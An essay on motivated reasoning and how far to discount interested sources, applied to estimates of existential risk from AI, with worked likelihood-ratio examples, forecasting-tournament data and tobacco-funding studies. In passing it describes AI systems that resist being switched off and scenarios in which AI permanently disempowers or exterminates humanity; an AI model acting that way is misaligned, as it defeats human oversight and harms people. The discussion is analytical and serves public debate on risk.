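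The null result for party endorsements is harder to reconcile with Team Spain. The results may differ because a statement about Nobel prizes directly flatters a team, whereas a Democrat loses little if ranked-choice voting turns out to be a bad idea. Little and Nunnari also concede that their method can't detect a wish that only shifts a person's prior, as in the engineer's case.

### A fair crowd that looks biased

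Even if every evaluator reasons fairly, the public may hear from an unrepresentative few. Linch Zhang gives the example of cryptocurrency in *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism* (2021). The people who know most about it tend to be enthusiasts, because those who thought it worthless seldom spent years studying it. The experts as a group would therefore be optimistic about its future even if each had judged the evidence honestly.

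To see how strong this effect can be, suppose many evaluators judge the risk of an AI catastrophe, and their estimates centre on 5%. They make honest errors in both directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, so about two thirds give figures between 2% and 12.5%. Suppose also that only some of them care enough to write about it. The table gives the typical figure readers would then see, calculated by averaging the writers' log-odds and converting the result to a percentage.

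| Who writes about the risk | Typical figure in print |
|---|---|
| The most worried tenth | 23% |
| The most worried half | 10% |
| Everyone | 5% |
| The least worried half | 2.3% |
| The least worried tenth | 0.9% |

If only the most worried tenth write, every published figure will be above 16%, and nine out of ten will be between 16% and 35%. A reader who saw people working independently agree this closely might well take it as strong confirmation. If the least worried tenth also write, the public argument will be between people who say 23% and people who say 0.9%. Each camp will think the other's view needs a psychological explanation, and the large majority in between will have published nothing.

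People's views also affect where they work. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous is more likely to join a safety charity, and less likely to join or stay at a company that builds AI. Staff at the two would then hold different views even if working there had changed nobody's mind.

Selection also affects which arguments people hear. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere explains why very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, make him uneasy. One reason is that people have put much more effort into finding and spreading arguments for the danger than into looking for replies. He still considers the risk important, but he thinks something has gone wrong when people treat catastrophe as almost certain.

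Suppose there are twenty good arguments to be found on each side. Full-time researchers have found fifteen that point to danger, while critics working in their spare time have found three that point to safety. A reader who starts at 5%, and who fairly gives each argument a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in its own direction, will end up at 32%. If people had found all forty, she would have stayed at 5%.

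This overstates the problem if many of the fifteen arguments restate one another, as arguments about AI often do, because a sensible reader wouldn't count each in full. The imbalance may also be smaller than when Sempere wrote, since groups that oppose strict regulation now pay people to promote their side. Replies may also be scarce because the danger is real, which would make good ones hard to find. Sempere's point is a reason to be wary of judging by the number of arguments on each side, but it can't show which arguments are wrong.

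### What surveys and forecasts show

The best-known comparison of real evaluators comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023). The 169 participants included experts on various dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. They spent months estimating risks and trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

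That gap hardly narrowed after months of argument, or in a later study in which people from the two camps worked together. Selection could account for all of it, even if the experts' careers and the superforecasters' complacency played no part. If unselected evaluators centred on the superforecasters' 0.38%, with the same spread as before, the most worried twentieth of them would typically say 2.9%, almost exactly what the experts said. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

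That calculation shows only that selection would be enough to produce the experts' higher figures. Experts may also give higher figures because they know more. The institute later tested this indirectly in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), which scores the participants' forecasts for the first few years. Across all subjects, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Participants who had forecast well did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of long-term risk than the others.

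Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. Four of the questions concerned tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, the superforecasters had given about a 10% chance to the results that AI systems went on to achieve, and the experts about 25%, so the experts were less wrong. This counts somewhat in their favour on the larger question, since AI has to become very capable before it can pose an existential risk. But being right about fast progress would not show that they are right about how hard AI will be to control.

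In 2025 the institute also began surveying a standing panel of experts about the near future of AI. In the first results, computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from industry gave broadly similar forecasts. If financial interest strongly affected such forecasts, those from industry should have differed from the rest. But most of the questions were about what AI will do within a few years, and an employee who expects rapid progress may still want to believe that it will be safe.

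Larger surveys suggest that estimates of extinction risk are very noisy. Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and randomly assigned them different questions. One group estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Because the groups were random, a difference in motives can't explain why the median doubled.

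The average answer to the broader question was about 16%, far above the median, because some researchers gave very high figures. In the worked example, a standard deviation of about 2 would fit that pattern better than the 1 used in the table. Selection would then have a much larger effect, and the most worried tenth would typically say 64% and the least worried tenth 0.2%.

Most of the 1,580 researchers in the newer survey that Alexander cites were academics, so working for an AI company can't explain most of the answers, whichever side they took.

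Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts knew the least about such concepts.

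The correlation between reading about AI safety and worrying about it doesn't show that sceptics would worry more if they read more. People who aren't worried have little reason to read about the subject, and someone who dreads the conclusion may avoid it, and either would produce the same correlation. Field's survey does show that many of the people who disagree have not considered the same arguments.

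*Why They Disagree* (2025) examines what people said about AI risk in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It uses language models to break the speakers' reasoning into premises, then looks for the ones that divided the two sides. On existential risk, the speakers disagreed mainly about cause and effect, namely whether designers can determine how a complex system will behave or whether dangerous behaviour can emerge that nobody planned. They differed little in their moral values.

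This suggests that there is a real disagreement to discuss, but it doesn't rule out motivated reasoning as the cause. If Kunda is right, a person with a motive looks for a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, so we should expect her to have a respectable premise about complex systems and to believe it.

### Counting which way the errors lean

Zhang proposes a test that doesn't require knowing what an evaluator believed beforehand. An honest slip is about as likely to help a conclusion as to hurt it, so if motivated reasoning is common, people who recheck an organisation's work should find that most errors favour the conclusion it wanted. Suppose a reviewer finds ten mistakes in a report from an AI company, and nine of them make the risk look smaller. If each mistake were equally likely to go either way, the probability that at least nine would make the risk look smaller would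 be about 1 in 100.

Nobody seems to have applied this test systematically to estimates of existential risk. Kent's critique of the collider reviews came close, but he searched for errors in only one direction. A fair test needs someone who searches equally hard in both directions and counts only errors that both sides would recognise, such as a wrong sum, a misquoted source or a yearly probability presented as one for a century. Many of the numbers in a report like Carlsmith's are judgements, so a reviewer who would have chosen a different number hasn't found a mistake.

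Errors can also lean one way without a motive, as the CIA's forecasts of Soviet missiles probably did. Both groups in the tournament underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters, who had no obvious stake in it, underestimated it by more. The test would be more informative if it compared people with opposite interests who had worked from the same evidence. If a company's analysts mostly underestimated the danger and a charity's analysts mostly overestimated it, shared ignorance could not explain the difference, though what each group believed before it was hired still might.

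## What a suspected motive shows about an argument

If most of the mistakes in an AI company's risk report made the danger look smaller, readers would have good reason to trust the company's analysts less. But the mistakes wouldn't show that the danger is large, because correcting them might barely change the report's estimate.

A debunking argument holds that a belief is unjustified because of what caused it. Someone might make this one against the engineer who owns shares in an AI company:

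1. She would believe that the risk is small whether or not it is.
2. A belief formed in this way is unjustified.
3. So she should give up the belief, and everyone else should ignore it.

The same argument works against the charity researcher if we replace "small" with "large".

### Would she have believed it anyway?

The engineer's motive, which critics usually cite, isn't enough to show that she would believe the claim anyway, because people don't always believe what suits them. General Schriever had as much to gain from the missile scare as anyone, yet he reportedly stayed out of it. And if Kunda is right, the engineer can believe what she wants only while she can build a respectable case for it, so bad enough test results would change her mind.

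It would be more useful to know what she thought before she had the motive. Alexander looks for such evidence when he answers the charge that AI companies warn about extinction to raise their share prices. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took part in a long discussion about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. Others have warned at their own expense. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

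These facts make it hard to believe that the warnings began as a way to make money, but they don't rule out other motives. Yudkowsky and others who worried about AI also took part in the 2013 discussion, so Amodei could already have felt some loyalty to them, or wanted to do something important. Kokotajlo's sacrifice suggests that he was sincere, but people whose motives influence their reasoning are usually sincere too.

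Alexander also mentions that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with two researchers who now warn about AI, runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. Alexander leaves readers to connect the two facts. But LeCun was publicly dismissing fears of an AI takeover years before he founded that company. The test that clears Amodei of inventing his view for profit therefore partly clears LeCun too, though LeCun was already working for Facebook when he made those comments.

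### Causes and reasons

The engineer's belief could be reasonable even if she would still have held it had it been false. Someone who posts a letter believes it will arrive, and would believe this even if the post office were about to lose it. The belief is justified because letters rarely get lost. Likewise, an evaluator who expects no catastrophe this year would expect none even if one were about to happen without warning. The real problem with the engineer's belief is that she would have kept it whatever evidence she saw.

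Saying what caused a belief also does not by itself criticize it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who believes a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is a problem to learn that a belief was caused by something unrelated to its truth, such as a person's upbringing. Carter and McKenna (2020), in *Skepticism Motivated*, count White among those who doubt that it is much of a problem, and Yuval Avnur (2015) and Dion Scott-Kakures (2015) among those who think it can be. Katia Vavova, who also thinks it can be, proposed that a person should lower her confidence to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken.

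Under Vavova's rule, the engineer has reason to think her beliefs are wrong if she learns that shareholders give lower estimates than other people who have seen the same evidence. Learning that a film first got her interested in AI gives her no such reason, because she has learned only a cause of her beliefs.

A motive can even improve someone's work. In *Confessions of a Motivated Reasoner*, the philosopher Josh May admits that he wanted to prove his skill by exposing mistakes in research on disgust, especially research that helped his intellectual opponents. This motive made him examine the studies very carefully, and it had no bearing on whether the flaws he found were real.

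### Lewis's objection

Even if the engineer is unjustified because she believes only what suits her, her argument could still be sound. The writer C. S. Lewis coined the term "Bulverism" for the habit of overlooking this. Its imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver, was five when he heard his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replied that his father only said so because he was a man.

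Futility Closet (2023) reprints part of Lewis's essay, in which he compares an argument to a sum. If a man says he has a large bank balance, you have to go through his accounts, not study his wishes, to find out whether this is wishful thinking. If the accounts are wrong, you may then ask what caused his mistake. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for the wider mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of by the evidence for it.

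Lewis also complained that people who argue this way treat their opponents' beliefs as having causes and their own as having reasons (quoted in A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*, 2017). Most beliefs have both causes and reasons. The charity researcher may have started to worry about AI because her friends did, but she may still have a good argument for worrying.

Ignoring someone's opinion means going back to the view held before hearing it, not adopting the opposite one. A stopped clock that shows noon is no evidence either way about whether it is noon. Someone who decides that a safety charity would have put the existential risk at 10% whatever the evidence should return to her earlier estimate. If she drops below that estimate to 0.1% because the charity is biased, she is treating its bias as evidence that the risk is low.

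### When nobody can check the sum

Lewis's advice works well if we can see the accounts and they contain only facts. But if the man tells us his balance without showing us the accounts, we have only his word, and it matters a great deal whether he is trying to get a loan. The engineer is in this position if she says she has seen her company's internal tests and found them reassuring. Outsiders can't examine her reasons, so they have to decide how far to trust her.

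The accounts might also include a painting that the man values at £50,000. We can check his addition, but we can't check his valuation unless we know about art. Carlsmith's report is similar. Readers can easily multiply his six probabilities, but they can't look up whether the chance that AI systems permanently take nearly all of humanity's power should be 40% or 20%. They can examine any explanation an evaluator gives for such a figure. The less she explains, the more they depend on her judgement, so the more her motives matter.

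Finally, the man might have left out a second account that is deeply overdrawn. Every figure he shows us could then be correct, and checking them again wouldn't reveal the omission. A report on AI could similarly describe four safety methods that worked and omit five that failed, or do the reverse. A motive can't show that anything is missing, but it gives a reader some idea of what to look for.

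Most arguments about existential risk combine parts that readers can check with parts they have to take on trust. It would therefore be a mistake either to ignore the engineer's motive or to reject her whole argument because of it.

### Calling an opponent biased

When we can't check the sum, we can't follow Lewis's advice to show that someone is wrong before explaining why, so we need some other reason to think she is biased. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) discusses an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a school music contest, you are convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father.

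You can reasonably give the father's opinion less weight, because parents rarely judge their own children impartially. You would have this reason even if you hadn't heard either player, and Christensen requires that kind of independence. His requirement rules out reasoning that Kirsten was better, so the father is wrong, so he must be biased. Ballantyne calls this "dogmatic dismissal" and points out that it would let you reject anyone who disagreed with you, including people who know far more than you do.

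Ballantyne considers two other ways to establish that an opponent is biased. The first applies when the evidence is so strong that only bias could explain why an informed person resists it. His example is clever members of the Flat Earth Society who have seen photographs of the Earth from space. Nobody in the dispute over existential risk has evidence that strong. The second is to reason that one side must be biased and that it isn't one's own. The philosopher Richard Fumerton did this openly, saying that he had more self-knowledge than many other academics, though he admitted that this risked making him sound like "a bit of a jerk". Ballantyne replies that people usually can't feel their own biases and tend to see more bias in others than in themselves.

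He compares us to a pilot flying a small plane above 10,000 feet, where thin air can starve her brain of oxygen without her noticing. She has calculated that she has enough fuel. Even if her sum is right, she should trust it less, and checking it again with the same brain won't help, so she needs an oxygen gauge. Her knowledge about thin air is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable her reasoning is rather than about the fuel.

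Ballantyne describes an experiment that tested how little people notice their own impairment. Two scientists planned to sit for an hour in a chamber at very low air pressure. Onlookers let some air in after seeing that the two had turned blue and could hardly stand. The notes from inside the chamber include a barely legible complaint that "some bastard has turned tap".

Even the case against Aksel's father could fail, because he might be a professional contest judge specially trained to avoid favouritism. Similarly, the engineer might have a colleague whose job is to attack her estimates. A critic ought to look for such safeguards before calling her biased, but people who disagree with someone usually look only for signs of bias. Ballantyne accepts that we can sometimes dismiss an opinion as biased, for instance when an oil company has paid for it. But he thinks we can't safely do so in most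 serious disputes, and should therefore let disagreement lower our confidence more than we would like.

### Doubt that spreads to good reasoners

Carter and McKenna, writing about politics, think motivated reasoning threatens more beliefs than the obviously biased ones. They imagine a student, Tim, who trusts whatever the people around him approve of. He happens to grow up in a family that approves of good climate science. He correctly believes that the world is warming and has read excellent evidence for it, but in another family he would have rejected the same evidence.

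They argue that Tim's belief is unjustified because he accepts good reasons only because of who approves of them. He resembles Rae, who trusts only French mapmakers and so dismisses evidence from an Italian but believes the same evidence from a Frenchman. An evaluator who accepts every argument about AI that her friends accept would have the same problem, even if her friends were right. This criticism of Tim and Rae does not make the climate evidence weaker or the map less accurate.

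Another student, Diane, believes in global warming because the evidence is good, and she doesn't care who approves. Then she learns from research on motivated reasoning that it is common, that clever people do it too, and that she might not notice herself doing it. She can no longer rule out that she did. On some theories of knowledge, this doubt makes her belief unjustified even though she made no mistake, so reading about bias could leave her worse off.

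Carter and McKenna say they are describing how far the doubt might spread and have not proved that it does. They also concede that real people have more complicated reasons than Tim and Diane. If Diane thinks there is a small chance that her wishes misled her, she can keep her belief and become slightly less confident in it.

Another reply is to question the psychology. Maarten van Doorn argued in 2023 that much of the usual evidence doesn't show people being irrational, because people with good grounds for a belief can reasonably be harder on information that contradicts it, like the reader who distrusted the panel. Carter and McKenna also rely heavily on the legal scholar Dan Kahan, who found that people who are better with numbers are more divided along political lines. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (Glüer-Pagin and Spectre, 2024) has since re-examined how that effect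 is supposed to arise.

Carter and McKenna themselves mention some evidence that motivated reasoning doesn't affect experts' judgements within their own field, but no one is an expert on the fate of civilisation.

### When both sides have a motive

Experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave higher risks than the superforecasters did. Somebody suggested that motivated reasoning might explain the difference, and a reader objected that this explanation was too easy to vary. Experts might exaggerate the danger because their work depends on it, but AI developers might equally play it down to protect their profits and status. The same explanation could also be given for nuclear war or climate change by changing only the name of the risk. An explanation that would have fitted the opposite result equally well gets no support from the actual result.

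Both camps now make such accusations about money. Johnston (2026) writes in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that critics have accused people who warn about AI of running a paid campaign to promote left-wing politics or to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. He replies that industry insiders and political groups are spreading this accusation for their own reasons. Even if both accusations are true, they don't show whether people can control a superintelligent machine.

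Suppose a reader has heard 23% from the most worried writers and 0.9% from the least worried. If she decides that their motives would have led both groups to give these figures whatever the evidence, she has learned nothing from either figure and should return to her earlier estimate and whatever arguments she can check. A figure in the middle would be a good guess only if she knew that the two biases were about equally strong.

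A survey by Kahan and his colleagues, which Carter and McKenna cite, shows how splitting the difference can go wrong. Among Americans on the political left, 78% thought most scientists agreed that the world was warming, compared with 19% on the right. On the right, 37% thought most scientists agreed that there were safe ways to bury nuclear waste, compared with 20% on the left. The National Academy of Sciences had reported a scientific consensus on both points. Someone who concluded from each side's political motives that scientists must be divided would have been wrong both times.

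People who dismiss opponents for having a motive can't consistently trust themselves when they have one too. If a worried researcher has been ignoring sceptics because they own shares, and then admits that her own salary depends on the danger, she has to take their disagreement more seriously or find a better reason to set it aside. The same applies to a sceptic who dismisses researchers because of their grants but has built a reputation on doubting them.

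The two explanations may not be equally good, however. Alexander's facts about Amodei and Kokotajlo count against the profit motive because they could have come out differently. Somebody could test the sceptics similarly by asking engineers for their estimates before they join an AI company and again after they receive shares. If their estimates fell, but those of friends who followed the same news and worked elsewhere did not, readers would have good reason to rely less on what the engineers say. That result would give readers no reason to discount a sceptic who had never worked for an AI company.

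### Pinker and Alexander

A public argument in autumn 2026 shows how claims about people get mixed up with claims about the risk. The psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted predictions of an AI catastrophe since at least 2018. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast in which an AI exterminates humanity in one ending. On 20 September, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. He accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI only because they are male and that nobody should trust them because they have "unconventional lifestyles". The first claim, if anyone made it, matches what Bulver's mother told his father almost word for word.

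In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate and apologised for any offence. He still thought most of the scenarios preposterous, but said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) promised to answer Pinker's arguments first and question his honour afterwards, which is roughly the order Lewis recommended. Pinker published a much longer reply in November. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) observes that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate but not ban it.

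The table sorts some of their claims, including two from a passage by Pinker in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023).

| Claim | Who made it | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Each generation of AI is smarter than the last, and nobody has a good argument for where this will stop | Alexander | The risk |
| Any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment | Pinker | The risk |
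| The case for catastrophe adds one dubious assumption to another | Pinker, in Marginal Revolution | The argument for the risk |
| Pinker has kept doubting that AI would get smarter, and has kept being wrong | Alexander | Pinker's record |
| Alexander's probabilities are "moods with decimal points" | Pinker, according to Robbins | How Alexander got his figures |
| The people who worry about AI overlap with the rationalist and effective altruist movements | Pinker, in Marginal Revolution | The people who worry |
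| Pinker is stubborn, and his writing on AI is dishonourable | Alexander | Pinker's character |

The disagreement about AI would be the same without the last two rows. The claim about dubious assumptions is easy to use, even though it looks like an insult, because a reader can list the assumptions and examine each one.

Pinker's record is a fact about a person, but it bears on the risk for anyone who would otherwise take his word that progress will slow down. Alexander cites doubts that Pinker expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The last is weaker evidence of a poor record than it seems, because Pinker doubted only that AI would improve "exponentially", and something can improve a lot without doing that. A poor record also doesn't refute his argument that even a brilliant machine has to learn by experiment. His errors may come from a mistaken theory of intelligence rather than stubbornness.

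Pinker (2026) treats Alexander's record similarly in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. He notes that 2027, which the forecasters had called the most likely year, was only about six weeks away. The passage he quotes from the forecast puts extinction in mid-2030, but a reader could easily take 2027 to be the predicted date. He adds that Alexander's estimates of one in five to one in three make extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the next Republican presidential nomination. This comparison makes the estimates sound odd but gives no reason for a lower one.

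The remark about moods is more serious. If Alexander can't explain why he says one in three rather than one in thirty, readers are relying on his judgement, and his hopes, fears and friendships become relevant. But the same is true of anyone who puts the risk close to zero without explaining why, even if she never gives a number.

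## How far to discount a source with an interest

A reader who can't check a speaker's reasons still has to decide how much his statement should change her mind. She can estimate its likelihood ratio, which is the probability that he would make the statement if the danger were real, divided by the probability that he would make it if it weren't. His interest matters only through its effect on these two probabilities. Usually it makes him more likely to say the same thing even if it's false, which brings the ratio closer to 1.

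Suppose a reader puts the risk at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A campaigner who warns people for a living has a 60% chance of warning her if the danger is real and a 50% chance if it is not. His warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and raises her estimate to about 12%. A safety inspector who seldom raises an alarm without cause also has a 60% chance of warning her if the danger is real, but only a 10% chance if it is not. His warning has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises her estimate to 40%, even if he uses the same words.

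If the inspector says nothing, her estimate falls to just under 5%, whereas the campaigner's silence lowers it only to about 8%.

The campaigner's warning still raises her estimate slightly. A discounted statement should move her away from its claim only if the speaker is more likely to make it when it is false. For example, a company might praise its safety work mainly in weeks when it has an accident to hide. But she would need evidence of that habit beyond the speaker's ordinary interest in the answer.

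She will seldom know the two probabilities, but she can get some idea of them by taking a question that scientists have since settled and counting what people with a similar interest said about it.

### Passive smoking

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews, published between 1980 and 1995, of whether passive smoking is harmful. Passive smoking raises the risk of heart disease and lung cancer, yet 39 of the reviews concluded that it was not harmful. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those 39. Two assessors rated the quality of each article without knowing who had written it. After allowing for quality, topic, year and peer review, Barnes and Bero found that only a tie to the industry was associated with a verdict of "not harmful".

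From the reported odds ratio of 88.4, we can work out that about 31 of the reviews came from authors with tobacco ties and about 75 from others. We can then estimate roughly how often each group said "not harmful" when that was false. We can't observe how often they would have said it if it had been true, but that rate can't exceed 100%, which limits how strong the verdict could be as evidence. The table applies that limit to a reader who starts out undecided.

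| Authors | Said "not harmful" | Highest possible likelihood ratio | A 50% credence that smoke is harmless becomes at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tobacco ties | 29 of 31 (94%) | 1.07 | 52% |
| Without tobacco ties | 10 of 75 (13%) | 7.5 | 88% |

A reader in 1995 who knew which reviews had tobacco-linked authors could have practically ignored the linked reviews that found no harm. The two or so linked reviews that found harm deserved her close attention, because authors with such ties rarely reached that conclusion.

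*Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, the BMJ's news report on the study, presents the odds ratio as meaning that authors with tobacco ties were "88 times more likely" to find no harm. They were about seven times as likely, at 94% against 13%. The odds ratio is larger because it compares odds of 29 to 2 with odds of 10 to 65. The report also notes that three quarters of the reviews did not disclose who had paid for them, so many readers could not have known to discount them.

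These counts don't show that money changed anybody's mind. According to a history published by the European Environment Agency, the industry mainly wanted to keep the health risks controversial, so it paid for research that supported its position and attacked or suppressed research that didn't. It could have done this by funding scientists who already thought smoke was harmless. The reader's discount is the same whether the money changed scientists' minds or only selected which scientists to fund, because either way she would have heard "not harmful" even if smoke was harmful.

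Sometimes the text itself changed, as *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes in the case of a cot death review funded by the tobacco industry. Defenders of such funding argue that academics keep the final say over what they publish. The article replies that the industry pays to get favourable messages published and spread.

### More ordinary sponsors

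Most sponsors are not trying to keep a false controversy alive, and their influence is usually smaller. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) pooled comparisons of drug and medical-device studies from 75 papers. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions.

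A careful check of the methods would not have revealed this. The sponsored studies did as well as the others on nearly every standard measure, and better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who is getting the real treatment). But their conclusions matched their own results less often, so a reader could partly protect herself by reading the results before the conclusions.

She can't work out how much to discount a sponsored study from the figure of 1.34 alone. Suppose half of all new drugs work, and independent researchers endorse 60% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Their endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 3, and they endorse 40% of drugs overall. At 1.34 times that rate, sponsored researchers would endorse about 54%. If all the extra endorsements went to drugs that don't work, the likelihood ratio of a sponsored endorsement would fall to about 1.3. But if companies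 sponsored better drugs, 84% of which worked, the ratio would still be 3 and she would have no reason to discount the endorsement. Lundh and colleagues think there is a real bias, so the right ratio is probably between 1.3 and 3.

Some fields look more like tobacco research. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* reports that, among reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight, three of four sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of 23 without industry sponsors. Four reviews are too few to support a precise discount. Here too, the quality of the methods was no guide, since most reviews in both groups had a high risk of bias.

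Readers should often expect good news from a sponsor. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Unfavourable results from such trials are rarer, so a reader may learn more from them.

Animal experiments on statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, show the danger of automatically discounting sponsored research. Authors with industry sponsors drew favourable conclusions in 18 of 19 studies, compared with 21 of 28 for other authors. But *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that the studies without industry money measured larger benefits. A reader who reduced the sponsored estimates would have moved them further from the independent ones.

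### Whether the AI companies' warnings are advertising

In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX called for slower AI development, saying the technology might become too powerful too soon. Many critics suspected that the warnings served the companies' interests.

Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the warnings work as advertising whether or not anyone intends it. He writes that companies that need so much capital have to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that customers will assume software able to end civilisation can manage their email. Richard Seymour makes a similar case in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026).

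Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds it suspicious that the warnings came just as people were organising against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms. Talk of extinction gives executives a convenient way to avoid discussing such harms. Critics also accuse the companies of wanting regulation that shuts out their rivals, which Alexander considers the most popular charge. If AI is that dangerous, governments might let only a few well-connected companies build it.

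All these charges imply that the companies would warn of danger even if there were none. If so, the companies resemble the campaigner, and their warnings should hardly change a listener's estimate of the danger. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real, and Lennard sets aside the question of what the executives believe.

In October 2026 Alexander replied that experts with no connection to the big companies are just as worried. Barnes and Bero made the same kind of comparison and found that 94% of reviews by people with tobacco ties concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, against 13% of other reviews. If working for an AI company makes no difference to how often people warn, listeners have no reason to discount an employee's warning because of her job. Alexander gives survey figures for academics but none for company staff, so the comparison is incomplete.

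He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and began campaigning about the danger in 2023. He says neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google until he quit that year to speak out, so Bengio is the better example.

The companies' honesty matters less when outsiders share their worry about extinction, because a listener who doubts Amodei can listen to Bengio instead. This doesn't rule out that companies use the worry as a distraction, since a company can choose which sincere worries to repeat and may prefer talking about extinction to talking about plagiarism or water use.

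Alexander's second reply is that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Besides the 2013 discussion, he quotes a 2017 podcast in which Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped to get them to cooperate. That year Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI might build a coalition of laboratories to prevent such a race. Hedley told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how they would raise more money and win. If Hedley remembers this correctly, Brockman, the colleague most concerned with profit, saw no benefit to the business in the plan.

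Amodei's long record of worry makes it unlikely that his general warning is a sales pitch, but it also makes the warning less informative about today's models. He was already worried in 2013, when AI could do very little, so he might well be worried now whatever his company's tests showed. A change in what he says would be more informative, and Alexander notes that the companies' warnings have recently become more dire and now include calls to slow down. A listener then has to judge whether alarming new evidence prompted the change or something else did, such as the trillion-dollar share offerings that Serazio mentions.

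Finally, Alexander says that if these plots were real they would be "incredibly dumb". Lennard reports that AI shares fell in the days after the September warnings, which fits his view. But Jacobin says the warnings haven't hurt business, and Serazio notes that investors have put in hundreds of billions of dollars since March 2023, when Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause. Both observations are weak evidence. Share prices fall for many reasons, and investors may have invested because the models improved, despite the warnings. A plan to shut out rivals would also take years to bring profits, so a bad week on the stock market hardly counts against it. Even if such a plan were foolish, that wouldn't rule it out, because executives sometimes adopt foolish plans.

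A listener can learn more from a warning's specific claims. An advertisement for AI would call it immensely powerful, but wouldn't need to add that its makers can't control it. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. It is hard to see how this would persuade a business to hand over its email. If Hubinger believed neither claim, he would be much less likely to say this than to say that AI is powerful, so his reply deserves a higher likelihood ratio.

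In his resignation thread, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and express them more strongly in private. If he is right, the companies' interests make the public warnings weaker, and a listener who discounts them as exaggerated is adjusting in the wrong direction. But the listener has only Coxon's word for what people told him privately.

### People who gave up money

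Listeners find Coxon and Kokotajlo persuasive partly because each risked losing money. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, saw the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. She says, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, that it banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all the shares they had earned. Kokotajlo refused, and thought the shares probably made up at least 85% of his family's wealth.

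Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and that he had not known about it, as Hannah Getahun reported for Business Insider. The company later told former employees that it would not cancel their shares. Kokotajlo may therefore have lost nothing, but his refusal is still evidence of sincerity because he expected it to cost him a lot of money.

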